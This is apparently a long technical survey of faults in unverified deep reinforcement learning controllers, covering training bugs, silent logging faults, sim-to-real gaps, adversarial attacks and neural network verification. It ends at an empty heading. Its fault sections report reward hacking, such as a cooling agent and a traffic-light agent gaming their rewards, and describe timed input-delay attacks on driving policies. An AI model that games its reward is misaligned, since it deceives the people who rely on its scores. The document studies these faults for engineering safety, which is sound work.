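# Software faults in unverified deep reinforcement learning policies and the architectures that contain them

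## Learned policies, faults and failures: the basic terms

Deep reinforcement learning builds a controller by trial and error. A training program has a neural network try actions, usually in a simulator, scores the results, and adjusts the network to raise the scores. The finished network, called a policy, takes the machine's observations as input and outputs its next action. Researchers have trained policies to drive cars, guide robots and dock spacecraft, often for problems where the world's behaviour is too complicated to write down exactly. But usually nobody can prove how the network will behave in every situation. It may command a dangerous action, respond too late, or stop responding while the machine is moving.

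### A car that keeps its lane and its distance

In *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options*, De Cooman and Suykens (2025) trained a virtual driver for a simulated three-lane highway. At every time step, the driver receives an observation and responds with an action. The observation is a list of numbers that includes the car's speed, its offset from the lane centres, and the distances and relative speeds of the vehicles around it. In the simplest version of their set-up, the action is a desired change in speed and sideways position, which lower-level controllers carry out. The driving agent in *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Su, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) sets acceleration and steering directly.

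After each action the simulator returns a reward, the number that training is meant to increase. De Cooman and Suykens use a weighted average of four penalties, for following too closely, driving at the wrong speed, drifting from the lane centre and failing to keep right, with an extra penalty for a collision. Much of the work of designing a reward is ruling out bad solutions. For example, a car can avoid crashing by never moving, so *XAI-Guided Fourier Domain Generalisation for Pure-Simulation Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives its lane-following policy up to 1.5 points per step for progress along the lane and subtracts points for stopping, pointing the wrong way and driving too close to the lane edge. Once the car has no valid position in any lane, the reward is fixed at −5. Legitimate exceptions to a penalty need their own terms. *Integrated Automated Car Following and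 Lane-changing control* (2026), for instance, penalises distance from the centreline but adds a separate reward for moving sideways towards a better lane.

Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards at successive steps, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a crash a hundred steps ahead counts a little over a third as much as a crash now.

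One common method trains two networks side by side. The critic estimates the return from taking a given action in a given situation. The actor is the policy itself, and training adjusts its weights (the numbers inside a neural network) so that it favours actions with higher estimates. The training program adds random noise to the actions so that the policy tries new ones. It stores the results and draws batches from them for the next round of adjustment.

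Before release, developers normally switch off the noise and freeze the weights. The policy is then fixed software. It does not learn from a near miss on the road, so any fault in it remains until somebody retrains it.

### The closed loop

In a closed loop, each action changes the world and so changes the next observation. A driving policy that steers slightly left is further left at the next step, and its next observation comes from that position. An image classifier, by contrast, receives the same next photograph whether or not it mislabels the current one.

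A policy's small mistakes are hard to judge. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, point out that a policy can be robust at every step and still violate safety over a long run, because its errors compound. Suppose a policy steering a car makes ten decisions a second, and the car drifts 2 centimetres towards the lane edge with each one. After five seconds the car has moved a metre, though none of the fifty actions would have looked alarming alone. The drift may also carry the car into positions that were rare in training, where there is less reason to trust the network's output.

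The environment also keeps changing while the controller computes. Su and colleagues stress that a real-time controller must produce the right values at the right time. At 30 metres per second, a vehicle travels 3 metres further if a correct braking command arrives a tenth of a second late.

### From fault to failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the usual definitions of failure, error and fault. A failure is an event in which the behaviour a system delivers departs from correct behaviour. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, since someone has to decide where the chain of causes starts. A fault can lie dormant until some input activates it. Many errors never cause a failure, because the program overwrites the wrong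 value or never uses it.

*Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a small example of the whole chain. The experimenters wanted a simulated vehicle to drive fast and far, so they set a high reward for speed. The resulting policy only accelerated, and its runs soon ended in collisions.

The original fault was a badly chosen number in the reward. Training with that reward produced a fault in the policy's network weights, where nobody could locate it. The error occurred when the car approached a slower vehicle and the network computed "accelerate". The failure occurred when the car accelerated, which led to the crash. The same weights would have done no harm on an empty road, so a test there would not have revealed the fault.

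Whether an event is a failure or a fault depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Avižienis and colleagues treat the failure of a component as a fault in the larger system that contains it. A dangerous command is therefore a failure of the policy and a fault in the car. The car can still behave correctly if another part stops the command before it reaches the wheels, and fault tolerance depends on this possibility.

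Software faults are in the training code, the learned weights, the inference code that runs the network, or the operating system beneath it. Hardware faults are in physical parts, such as a worn sensor or a memory chip disturbed by radiation.

### What "verified" means

Avižienis and colleagues use "verification" broadly, for any check of a system against given properties, including testing. In arguments about learned controllers, the word has a stricter meaning, which is proving that a stated property holds in a stated model of the world. A policy without such a proof for the conditions in which it will run is unverified, however much it has been tested.

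A yearly competition for verification tools includes a problem very close to the running example. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 edition, in which a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls the acceleration of a car following another car. The three ingredients of the proof are easy to see in this problem.

- The property is that the gap must stay at or above 10 + 1.4v, where v is the following car's speed. At 30 metres per second that comes to 52 metres.
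- The model consists of equations of motion for both cars and a range of starting states. The gap begins somewhere between 79 and 100 metres, the following car travels at 30 to 30.2 metres per second, the leading car is slightly faster, and then the leading car brakes with a fixed command of −2.
- The proof must cover every starting state in those ranges for the next five seconds, which is fifty decisions of the network.

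CORA, one of the competing tools, does this by reachability analysis. It starts with the whole set of starting states and uses the network and the equations to compute, at each step, a region that is certain to contain every state the cars could be in. If no region breaks the distance rule, no run can break it. CORA needed about three seconds. But the regions can include states the cars can't reach, so a region that crosses the limit does not prove that a car would. The answer is then "unknown" unless the tool can also produce a specific run that breaks the rule.

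The result holds only if the leading car brakes at one set rate and the network receives the exact distance with no sensor noise, and the guarantee ends after five seconds. The network derives from model predictive control, a conventional method that plans a short way ahead at each step, and not from reinforcement learning.

Policies trained with reinforcement learning were harder for CORA to verify. It verified an ordinarily trained robot-navigation policy, but needed 412 seconds to cover six seconds of motion. A second policy for the same task, trained to allow for disturbed inputs, took a little over two seconds. For a spacecraft-docking policy, CORA returned "unknown". The simulated runs looked stable, but the regions CORA computed grew until they were useless.

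An easier kind of proof does not model the closed loop. Given a set X of observations and a set Y of forbidden actions, it shows that the policy f never maps an observation in X to an action in Y, for example that the car never accelerates when the gap is under 20 metres. Marzari and colleagues call this step-wise verification and consider it the most mature class of tools for learned policies. It needs no model of traffic, but without one it cannot establish that the car will not collide, because a collision results from many decisions.

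### What a typical policy lacks

A reviewer of hand-written cruise control software can check the requirement "brake when the gap is too short" against the lines of code that implement it. The docking policy, with its two layers of 256 neurons, consists of roughly 67,000 learned numbers (calculated from its layer sizes), and no single number corresponds to a requirement.

The reward cannot stand in for the missing specification. It is a weighted sum, so a policy can make up for a short gap with a better speed. De Cooman and Suykens note that penalties become harder to manage as constraints multiply, and they keep the rule against rear-end collisions out of the reward. They impose it as a hard limit on the actions. The distance Δx to the vehicle ahead must satisfy

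min(Δx, Δx + v_L²/2b − v_F²/2b) > Δx_safe

where v_L and v_F are the speeds of the leading and following vehicles, b is the hardest braking either can manage, and Δx_safe is a fixed margin. Take a follower at 30 metres per second, a leader at 20, and braking of 5 metres per second squared. The follower needs 90 metres to stop and the leader 40, so the gap must exceed 50 metres plus the margin.

One can write a precise safety property for a learned driver, at least for something as simple as distance. An accurate world model is harder to write. The other vehicles in that simulator follow fixed rules that imitate rudimentary human driving, so a proof about them would not cover real traffic.

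The remaining obstacle to verification is network size. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) argues that formal verification is still resource-intensive and does not scale to the large networks in modern self-driving software. That point is more defensible than the paper's general claim that machine-learning components are "inherently unverifiable", which is too strong because the competition tools did verify several small networks.

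### Where the effort should go

The classical ways to handle faults are to prevent them, remove them before release, or tolerate them in operation. Avižienis and colleagues add forecasting, which estimates how many faults remain and their likely consequences.

For the car that only accelerated, prevention would have meant designing a better reward from the start. The experimenters used removal instead. They saw the collisions, traced them to the speed reward and lowered it. Avižienis and colleagues advise checking again after every correction, in case the repair has caused new problems, and this case shows why. The retrained vehicles learned to change lanes to survive longer, but then got stuck switching lanes endlessly, and the experimenters had to add a constant reward for driving in the rightmost lane. Tolerance would have meant leaving the faulty policy in place and adding a safeguard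 to the car to keep it from hitting anyone.

None of the responses is perfect, and Avižienis and colleagues expect a dependable system to combine them. For learned policies, there are four competing views on which response the safety claim should mainly depend on.

Four proposals address faults in learned policies. The first is to verify and test the policy itself before it controls anything that matters. The second is to run several differently built controllers and let a vote overrule the one that goes wrong. The third, known as the Simplex architecture, is to leave the policy unverified and keep a simple, verified backup controller ready, with a monitor that switches to it in time. The fourth is to have a protective component, often called a shield, replace individual unsafe actions, and to have the policy learn from the corrections.

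They differ on whether the assurance effort should go into the policy, the independence of several controllers, a small backup and its monitor, or the component that corrects each action.

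## How an unverified policy fails in operation

Whichever part of the system receives the assurance effort must deal with the same faults. These come from mistakes in training, inputs unlike the training data, deliberate interference, and the software and hardware around the network.

### Mistakes in training

*Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues, 2021) is an early catalogue of these mistakes. It draws on 761 requests for help from developers: 329 answered questions on the programming forum Stack Overflow and 432 closed issues on the code-hosting site GitHub. Excluding ordinary programming errors and bugs in the frameworks themselves left 27 clear cases of 11 types. In one case, a developer training a network to balance a pole on a moving cart had forgotten to make the program try random actions. The network kept choosing whatever it already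 rated highest, and its score stayed low. Of the 19 developers and researchers who answered a follow-up survey, 63% had met this fault and called it both serious and hard to fix.

Twenty-seven cases is a small sample. People ask for help mostly when training visibly fails, so a catalogue built from their questions will include few faults that leave a policy appearing to work. Nikanjam and colleagues also left out badly designed rewards, which three of their respondents raised.

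*μPRL* (Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) used 2,787 posts to extend the catalogue to 48 types of fault. These include poor reward functions and wrong signals for the end of an episode (one complete run from a starting state to a finish).

A wrong reward can produce a policy that scores well but behaves badly, which is called reward hacking. A developer who watches only the score will not see the fault. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) constructs two such cases. In one, an agent controls the cooling of a data centre, and its reward counts energy use at each instant. The agent swings the temperature setting up and down, which keeps instantaneous energy use low, but the building's temperature goes outside its limits over several steps. In the other, a traffic-light agent switches the signals back and forth, which raises the number of cars passing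 per second but makes the queues longer.

A wrong episode ending does its damage through the critic. After an ordinary step, the training program moves the critic's estimate towards

y = r + γV

where r is the reward just received and V is the critic's own estimate of the return from the next state. After a crash there is no next state, so the target should be y = r alone. Suppose a crash earns a reward of −5, γ is 0.99, and the critic's untrained guess for the wrecked car happens to be 100. With the correct signal the target is −5. If the program labels the crash as a mere time limit, the target becomes −5 + 99 = 94, and the critic learns that crashing is hardly worse than driving on. The opposite mistake, labelling a time limit as a true ending, teaches the critic that a car driving safely has no future.

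### Why tests and learning curves miss them

In mutation testing, an experimenter inserts a known fault into a program and checks whether the tests detect it. Learned policies complicate this because training is partly random. Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues (2023) point out in *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* that two people who train policies from the same specification can get different test results even when no fault is present. A comparison therefore needs many policies with the inserted fault and many without it.

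Thomas and colleagues derived 15 kinds of alteration from their catalogue and implemented eight, such as stopping training early or changing the discount factor. They trained ten healthy policies and ten altered ones for each setting, with matching random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices). They set aside alterations that made no detectable difference and those that ruined the policy almost everywhere. Then they tried two sets of tests on the rest:

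- The weak set contained the 50 starting positions, out of 200 random ones, in which the healthy policy was most firmly in control.
- The strong set contained 100 starting positions that a second network, trained to predict failures, had picked as likely to cause trouble.

In a simulated parking task, the weak tests exposed an average of 20% of the altered policies, and the strong tests, which searched for failures, exposed 95%. The weak tests caught none of the policies whose training had stopped too early. With another training algorithm on the same task, the averages fell to 3% and 53%, so even the strong tests missed nearly half of the faulty policies.

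Developers often rely on something weaker still, the learning curve, and assume the set-up works if the score rises during training. *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning* (Gou and Lu, 2026) tested that assumption at the connection between the environment (the simulator) and the trainer (the program that adjusts the network). The two often run as separate processes or on separate computers, and a value can change on its way between them without any error message.

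Gou and Lu trained policies on four simulated tasks and corrupted one kind of value at a time. They replaced observations with those from the previous step, set rewards to zero, clipped actions, inserted false episode endings and skipped steps. Each fault affected a single value, 1% of values or all values. On one task, they also tested rates of 0.1% and 10%. They ran each experiment with three random seeds.

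On that task, Pendulum, the policy has to swing a pendulum upright. Gou and Lu had previously accepted a run if its average score rose by at least 500 points. At doses up to 10% of values, this check caught only 1 of 21 faults, invented episode endings. It caught 9 when every value was wrong. A stricter check, which compared the final score with those of ten fault-free runs, did little better at the lower doses. When every reward was replaced by zero, the log showed a score of 0, the best possible on Pendulum, but the policies actually scored between −1,196 and −1,639.

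Such faults also happen by accident. Gymnasium, a library that many projects use to connect environments to trainers, had one in version 1.3. Under one setting, its statistics omitted the first reward and counted one step too few in every episode except each environment's first. Gou and Lu confirmed this with an artificial task whose five steps give rewards of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so every episode should log a return of 15. When two environments ran three episodes each, the first episode in each logged 15 and the other four logged 14. Version 1.4 corrects the error.

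On these tasks, silent faults mostly damaged the record of the experiment rather than the final policies. Gou and Lu ran all 1,060 final policies for 50 episodes each in a clean environment. Of the 728 runs with a fault at the connection that had passed both score checks, 723 produced policies no more than three standard deviations below the fault-free ones. In 888 of 900 cases, however, the final weights differed from those of the fault-free run with the same seed, and the reward faults also falsified the logged scores. A safety argument that cites training logs could therefore rely on false numbers even where the policy is sound.

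I would not extend the reassuring half of this result to a real car. Gou and Lu used a single training algorithm on simple simulations with frequent rewards, and they warn that rare rewards, camera images or real robots could change the picture. To detect the faults, they recorded every step on both sides of the connection and compared the records. On the three tasks where they tried this, it caught all 585 faulty runs, and on Pendulum it added a median of only 3% to training time.

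### Inputs unlike the training data

Training shapes a network's output only for inputs like those used in training. When an input is unlike any of these, or out-of-distribution, the network still produces an action, with no sign that anything is wrong. This is common when a policy is trained in a simulator, because every difference between the simulator and the real world changes the inputs.

Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026), in *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*, measured the effect with the video game Breakout, where a real-world failure harms nobody. They scored each policy on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is an average human. A policy trained for 10 million steps in simulation scored 11.6 in simulation. When they gave it images from a camera pointed at a screen showing the same game, its score fell to 0.006. With an emulated keyboard pressing the keys as well, it scored 0.02.

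The camera images were slightly blurred, darker and distorted, but a person could still play from them. The task also remained learnable, since a policy that Zhou and colleagues trained from the start through the camera and keyboard reached 0.49. The simulator-trained policy failed because its weights were fitted to clean images, a weakness that did not show in its simulated score.

Robot arms show smaller gaps between simulation and reality, though the policies in the next two cases were not trained by reinforcement learning. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), every policy succeeded more often in simulation than on the real arm, by 9 to 31 percentage points. One cause was that the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one and easier to knock out of place. *SimRetract* (2026) describes a surgical robot that takes over a retractor, the tool that holds a wound open, from a surgeon's hand.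 Removing the input that marks the instrument's outline lowered the robot's success rate from 94% to 88% in simulation, but from 90% to 22% on the real robot. An engineer who saw only the simulation results might have dropped that input as a minor refinement.

A policy's success rate can be higher or lower in simulation than in reality, depending on how harsh the simulator is. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) reports reinforcement-learning policies that did well in simulation but transferred badly to a real robot. It also reports policies that succeeded more often in reality, because the simulator varied conditions more widely than the laboratory did. *SO-101 Bench* advises treating simulated success as an upper bound on real success, which is reasonable for its own simulator but does not hold in general.

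### How small errors grow

A simple formula shows how fast errors compound in the closed loop. Let eₜ be the car's distance from its proper path at step t, let d be the new error that the policy adds at each step, and let a be the factor by which the loop multiplies the existing error. Then

eₜ₊₁ = a·eₜ + d

The earlier drift of 2 centimetres a step, which came to 1 metre after fifty steps, is the case a = 1, where old errors neither grow nor shrink. If a = 0.9, the policy corrects a tenth of the existing error at each step, and the total never exceeds 20 centimetres. If a = 1.1, the formula gives about 23 metres after fifty steps, but the car has left the road well before then and the formula no longer describes it.

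The size of a single error therefore matters less than whether the loop shrinks or amplifies it. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) traces large accumulated errors to an amplification factor with a magnitude above one. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes cases where the error over a whole run is exponentially larger than the error on the training examples.

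Both works concern policies that copy an expert's recorded actions. A reinforcement learning policy has an advantage over these because it encounters the results of its own mistakes during training and can learn to correct them. But it learns those corrections in the simulator. If the real car responds differently, or has drifted into unfamiliar positions, there is no particular reason to expect *a* to stay below one.

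### Adversarial inputs and opponents

Unfamiliar inputs can also be the work of an attacker. *RoAd-RL* (2026) credits Huang and colleagues with the first systematic demonstration against reinforcement-learning policies. They degraded policies trained with three different algorithms by means of the fast gradient sign method, which changes an observation x to

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL)

Here L measures how far the network has moved from its preferred action. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each number in the observation, the direction of change that raises L. The attacker shifts every number by the same small amount ε in that direction. The effects of these shifts on the output add up, whereas those of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out.

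The problem also occurs in driving. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) cites work in which small, carefully chosen changes to a driving policy's inputs caused it to take entirely different actions. Training against attacks only partly helps. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that even leading policies trained for robustness remained vulnerable to other perturbations.

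A recent attack uses only genuine but outdated sensor readings. Xiong and Chang (2026), in *STA*, trained driving policies in CARLA, an urban traffic simulator, and then trained an adversary against them. The driving policy receives a camera image and numbers for the car's speed and planned route. At a step of its choosing, the adversary can replace either the image or the numbers with those from ten steps earlier, up to 30 times in an episode of at most 50 steps. It observes the action the policy would have taken but has no access to the policy's weights, and it is rewarded only when the car collides.

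For a policy trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, the collision rates were as follows.

| Interference | Episodes ending in a collision |
|---|---|
| None | 6.8% |
| Old reading of one input, at random times | 4.0% |
| Old readings of both inputs, at random times | 12.0% |
| Small numerical changes, at times a learned attacker chose | 16.8% |
| Old reading of one input, at times the adversary chose | 35.6% |

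Delaying one input at random times did no measurable harm, but the same delays at chosen times multiplied the collision rate by five. A test that injected only random delays would therefore have passed this policy as robust. A check for impossible values would also accept the delayed readings, because each is a real reading from an earlier moment.

Robustness to one attack did not carry over to another. In Xiong and Chang's own reimplementation, a policy designed to withstand altered observations collided in 2.8% of episodes without interference, 18.6% under the timed delays and 32.2% under the small numerical changes. The collision rate of a driving policy that uses a vision-language model (a network trained on both images and text) rose from 2% to 62% when its images were delayed.

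These results come from simulation, and the threat model is demanding because the attacker has to intercept data between the sensors and the network. In the PPO case, it interfered about 24 times per episode. The rates show how much harm delays can do when an attacker times them, but give little indication of how often a real car would experience such delays.

An opponent can make a policy fail without access to its sensors. Another driver, for example, can brake or cut in to create a situation that the policy handles badly even though its observations are accurate. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* includes such adversarial behaviour between agents in its survey of attacks. Protecting the sensor data does not prevent these attacks, because the data are already correct.

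### Faults around the network

The car can fail even if the network is flawless, because the network depends on other software to deliver its inputs, run its arithmetic and pass on its commands.

**Late outputs.** A car that makes ten decisions a second has 100 milliseconds each time to read the sensors, run the network and send the command. The network usually takes about the same time to run at every step, but another program may occupy the processor, or data may wait in a queue. The command then arrives after the moment for which the network computed it.

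*LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) divides bugs in the libraries that run neural networks into crash bugs and silent bugs. Crash bugs cause visible failures such as exceptions, memory errors and endless hangs. The operating system can report a crash once the program has stopped, but a hung program may appear to the operating system to be running normally even though it outputs no commands. Silent bugs let the program continue with a wrong result, and they are hard to detect automatically because no general rule defines the correct result for every operation.

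**Stale sensor data.** Sensors deliver data at different times, so software pairs their messages by timestamp. As Xiong and Chang explain, it typically accepts two messages if their timestamps differ by less than a set tolerance. It does not check the messages' contents. Suppose a camera image waits half a second in a queue and gets its timestamp only when it leaves. The software will pair the image with the current speed, and the network will compute an action for a combination of image and speed that never occurred.

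**Conversion errors.** Developers often quantise a trained network, which means converting it to a more compact number format, so that it runs faster on a small computer. If the weights lie between −4 and 4 and the new format allows 256 evenly spaced values, neighbouring values are about 0.03 apart and rounding changes a weight by up to about 0.016. Together these changes usually have little effect, but they can change which action the policy chooses when two actions have nearly equal scores. Values outside the chosen range cause larger errors because the conversion replaces them with the nearest limit. A proof about the original network does not automatically cover the converted one.

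Some failures come from simple coding or configuration mistakes. Gou and Lu list a reported bug in PettingZoo 1.22, a library for training several agents together, that turned certain continuous actions into whole numbers, so a steering command of 0.7 would become 0. Thomas and colleagues also catalogue wrong run-time settings, such as leaving a policy's random exploration on after training.

### Wrong, late or missing actions

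Someone who watches only the commands leaving the policy cannot tell most of these causes apart. What is visible is one of three symptoms.

| Symptom | What the observer sees | Typical causes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong action | A command arrives on time but is unsafe | Bad reward or episode ending, unfamiliar input, attack, stale sensor data, conversion error |
| Late action | A command arrives after its deadline | Busy processor, queue, slow connection |
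| No action | No command arrives | Crash, hang, lost connection |

A timer is enough to detect a late or missing action. The two look identical at the deadline, so a safeguard has to respond before it is clear whether the command is still coming. A wrong action is harder to detect because it arrives on time and in the proper format. Recognising it requires information about the car's surroundings, such as the distance to the next car. A policy that keeps commanding "stay still" on a motorway is also producing wrong actions, even though the car appears to be doing nothing.

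The protective architectures act on these symptoms, whatever the cause. A monitor that blocks full acceleration behind a slower car works equally well whether the policy was trained with a bad reward or its network was badly converted. The cause matters when it also affects the safeguard. If the distance reading is half a second old, a monitor that uses the same reading may approve a command it should block.

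## The case for verifying and testing the policy before deployment

If a developer removes a fault before release, no other component has to catch it on the road. The other approaches work only if a safeguard succeeds at the critical moment, for example if a monitor detects the danger or a substitute command arrives in time.

A proof also covers inputs that no test reaches. If a driving policy receives ten numbers that can each take 256 values, there are about 1.2 × 10²⁴ possible observations. A computer that tested a billion of them every second would need about 38 million years to finish. A verifier works with whole ranges of inputs, so a single proof can cover every possible observation.

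### One decision or a whole run

Marzari and colleagues sort verification methods by the stretch of time they cover. Step-wise verification checks single decisions against a set X of inputs and a set Y of unsafe outputs. The policy f violates the property if

f(x) ∈ Y for some x ∈ X

that is, if at least one input in X produces an output in Y. Take a robot that measures distances with a laser scanner and can go forward, left or right. The network gives each action a score, and the robot takes the action with the highest. If an obstacle stands directly ahead, X contains the scanner's reading and every other reading within the range of its noise. Y contains all outputs in which "forward" scores highest. An input in X that leads to Y is a counterexample, and the developer can feed it to the network and watch the wrong decision happen.

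Multi-step verification covers the closed loop by checking whether any run from a given set of starting states can reach an unsafe state. The cruise-control proof, which covered two cars over five seconds, is an example. This is what people want to know, but checking it requires a model of how the world responds, and the possibilities multiply with every step.

The number of cases a verifier must cover can grow quickly, as an aircraft problem described by Sasaki and colleagues shows. In VerticalCAS, nine small networks advise a pilot once a second whether to climb or descend. While the advice is "clear of conflict", the pilot may accelerate gently upwards, gently downwards or not at all. Ten seconds of that advice allow 3¹⁰, or 59,049, sequences of choices, and the verifier has to cover them all.

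Approximation errors also build up, because the tool starts each step from the whole region it computed at the previous one, including states that no real run could reach. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) reports that such methods have succeeded mostly on small simulated systems, such as quadrotors and simplified cars.

### How a verifier bounds a network's output

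The simplest method, interval bound propagation, pushes a range of inputs through the network one operation at a time. A toy network with two neurons is enough to show how it works and where it goes wrong:

f(x) = relu(x) − relu(x)

Here relu(z), a common building block of neural networks, equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. When x ranges from 0 to 1, so does each neuron's output. The method keeps these two ranges but discards the fact that both neurons received the same x. It therefore allows for the first neuron outputting 0 while the second outputs 1, and it computes bounds of −1 and 1 on f, although the true output is always 0.

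Suppose outputs above 0.3 are unsafe. If the bound were entirely below 0.3, the property would hold, and if it were entirely above, every input would violate the property. The actual bound includes values on both sides of 0.3, so the result is inconclusive. The tool can then split the input range in half. For x from 0 to 0.5, each neuron outputs 0 to 0.5, so the bound shrinks to −0.5 to 0.5. The other half gives the same bound. Halving again gives −0.25 to 0.25 on each of the four pieces, which proves the property. This procedure of computing bounds, setting aside settled pieces and splitting the rest is called branch-and-bound.

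Better tools avoid much of the splitting by carrying formulas in x instead of bare ranges. For x between 0 and 1, relu(x) is simply x, so the formula is x − x = 0 and the tool has its answer at once. If x ranges from −1 to 1, relu has a kink at 0. The tool then encloses it between two straight lines, (x + 1)/2 above and αx below, where any slope α from 0 to 1 is valid. This gives

f(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − αx

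With α = 0 or α = 1, the right-hand side can reach 1, no better than the interval method. With α = 0.5, it is 0.5 everywhere. The verifier α,β-CROWN optimises slopes like this one automatically. It can also split the input range at the kink. Both neurons give 0 for negative x and x for positive x, so the output is exactly 0.

### Why the cost can explode

One input needs only a few cuts, but halving the range of each of 20 inputs once produces 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 boxes, and one round may not be enough. Splitting at the kinks has the same problem. Each neuron can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

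Better programming is unlikely to remove this difficulty in general, because the verification problem is NP-hard. Roughly, a verifier that was fast on every network could also quickly solve a huge family of logic puzzles for which nobody has found a fast general method. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe a benchmark built from 100 such puzzles. Each is a logical formula rewritten as a small network that can produce a forbidden output exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, so verifying the network determines whether the formula can be satisfied.

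Three of the tools in the competition solved all 100, and the other four solved between 10 and 59. Worst-case hardness does not determine how long a particular network takes to verify. Many neurons stay on one side of their kink for every input in a given set X, so the verifier never has to split them.

### What the tools solved in 2025

VNN-COMP is an annual contest in step-wise verification. In 2025, seven tools competed on 25 benchmarks, each a family of related problems with a time limit. Tools earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The table shows the results of the winner, α,β-CROWN, on seven benchmarks. "Solved" means the tool either proved the property or found a counterexample.

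| Benchmark | Purpose of the network | Parameters | Inputs | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Advising aircraft how to avoid a collision | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| LinearizeNN | Steering an aircraft along a taxiway | 203,000 | 4 | 60 of 60 |
| cersyve | Certifying the safety of simple controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 of 12 |
| LSNC-ReLU | Keeping a quadrotor stable | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
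| VGGNet16 | Classifying images | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet | Classifying images | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
| ViT | Classifying images | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |

The first four benchmarks concern control, and the tool solved every problem in them. When researchers first posed the ACAS Xu problems, some took days to solve and some runs never finished. In 2025, the tool solved each one within the 116-second limit. Of the 186 answers on ACAS Xu, 47 were counterexamples, which show that the network violates the property being checked.

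Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest network in the table has 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN settled all of its properties, though some let only a single pixel vary. The ViT networks are about two thousand times smaller, yet more than a third of their problems remained unsolved. They use the transformer architecture, whose operations are harder to bound than ReLU, and the benchmark's designers had filtered out the easy cases. The objection that verification does not scale to large networks is therefore incomplete, because difficulty also depends on how wide a range of inputs the proof must cover and which operations the network uses. A camera-driven policy is difficult in both respects if every pixel can vary.

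Kaulen and colleagues do not say that the networks in any of the four control benchmarks were trained by reinforcement learning. Marzari and colleagues compare verifiers on reinforcement-learning policies for tasks such as balancing a pole and landing a simulated spacecraft. The tools that propagate bounds scaled better than exact solvers as the number of properties grew. But the networks were small and fully connected, and the properties covered only the robustness of single decisions to sensor noise.

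Verifiers have bugs too. One benchmark in the competition contained 50 problems, each with a hidden counterexample. NeuralSAT and CORA reported proofs for 12 and 18 of these problems, respectively, which must be wrong if the counterexamples are genuine. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but its team had designed the benchmark. Kaulen and colleagues list checkable proofs as a longer-term goal for the tools. A safety argument for a real vehicle would need such proofs, because otherwise it would depend on trusting the verifier's code.

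### Certificates that cover a whole run

A certificate is a function that reduces a question about an entire run to a question about one step. The earlier formula for a car's distance e from its proper path makes a good example. Let the loop shrink the existing error by a tenth at each step and let the policy add a new error d of up to 2 centimetres in either direction:

eₜ₊₁ = 0.9·eₜ + d

The function B(e) = |e| − 20, in centimetres, is at most 0 when the car is within 20 centimetres of its path. One step later, the car's distance from the path is at most 0.9 × 20 + 2 = 20, so B is still at most 0. The same reasoning applies to every later step, so a car that starts within 20 centimetres of its path always stays within 20 centimetres. If the loop amplified errors by a factor of 1.1, this B would fail, because the distance could reach 1.1 × 20 + 2 = 24 centimetres after one step.

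B is a barrier function, which proves that a system never leaves a safe region. A Lyapunov function proves that a system settles at its target, because the function's value falls at every step until the system gets there. Without the new error d, the distance |e| would be a Lyapunov function.

Writing such a function by hand is impractical for a complicated policy, so researchers train a second network to serve as the certificate. The training program samples states and penalises the network wherever the one-step condition fails. According to Manganaris and colleagues, the resulting certificate may still be invalid, either because the chosen type of network cannot represent a valid one or because the samples missed a region where the condition fails. A verifier therefore has to check the certificate over the whole state space. If it finds a state that violates the condition, the developer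 can train the network on that state and check again.

The cersyve benchmark combines the certificate, the policy and the equations of motion into a single network, so that an ordinary verifier that checks one step at a time can establish a multi-step guarantee. Verification produced proofs for 6 of the 12 problems and counterexamples for the other 6. The counterexamples show that a trained certificate can be wrong, but the even split does not indicate how often training succeeds, because the set includes certificates from before and after fine-tuning.

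Marzari and colleagues conclude that learned certificates "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden", which seems right. Manganaris and colleagues say certificate methods have the advantage of needing no explicit model of the system. This is true of fitting a certificate to recorded runs, but proving the one-step condition for every state still requires some description of what the next state will be.

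### Probabilities in place of guarantees

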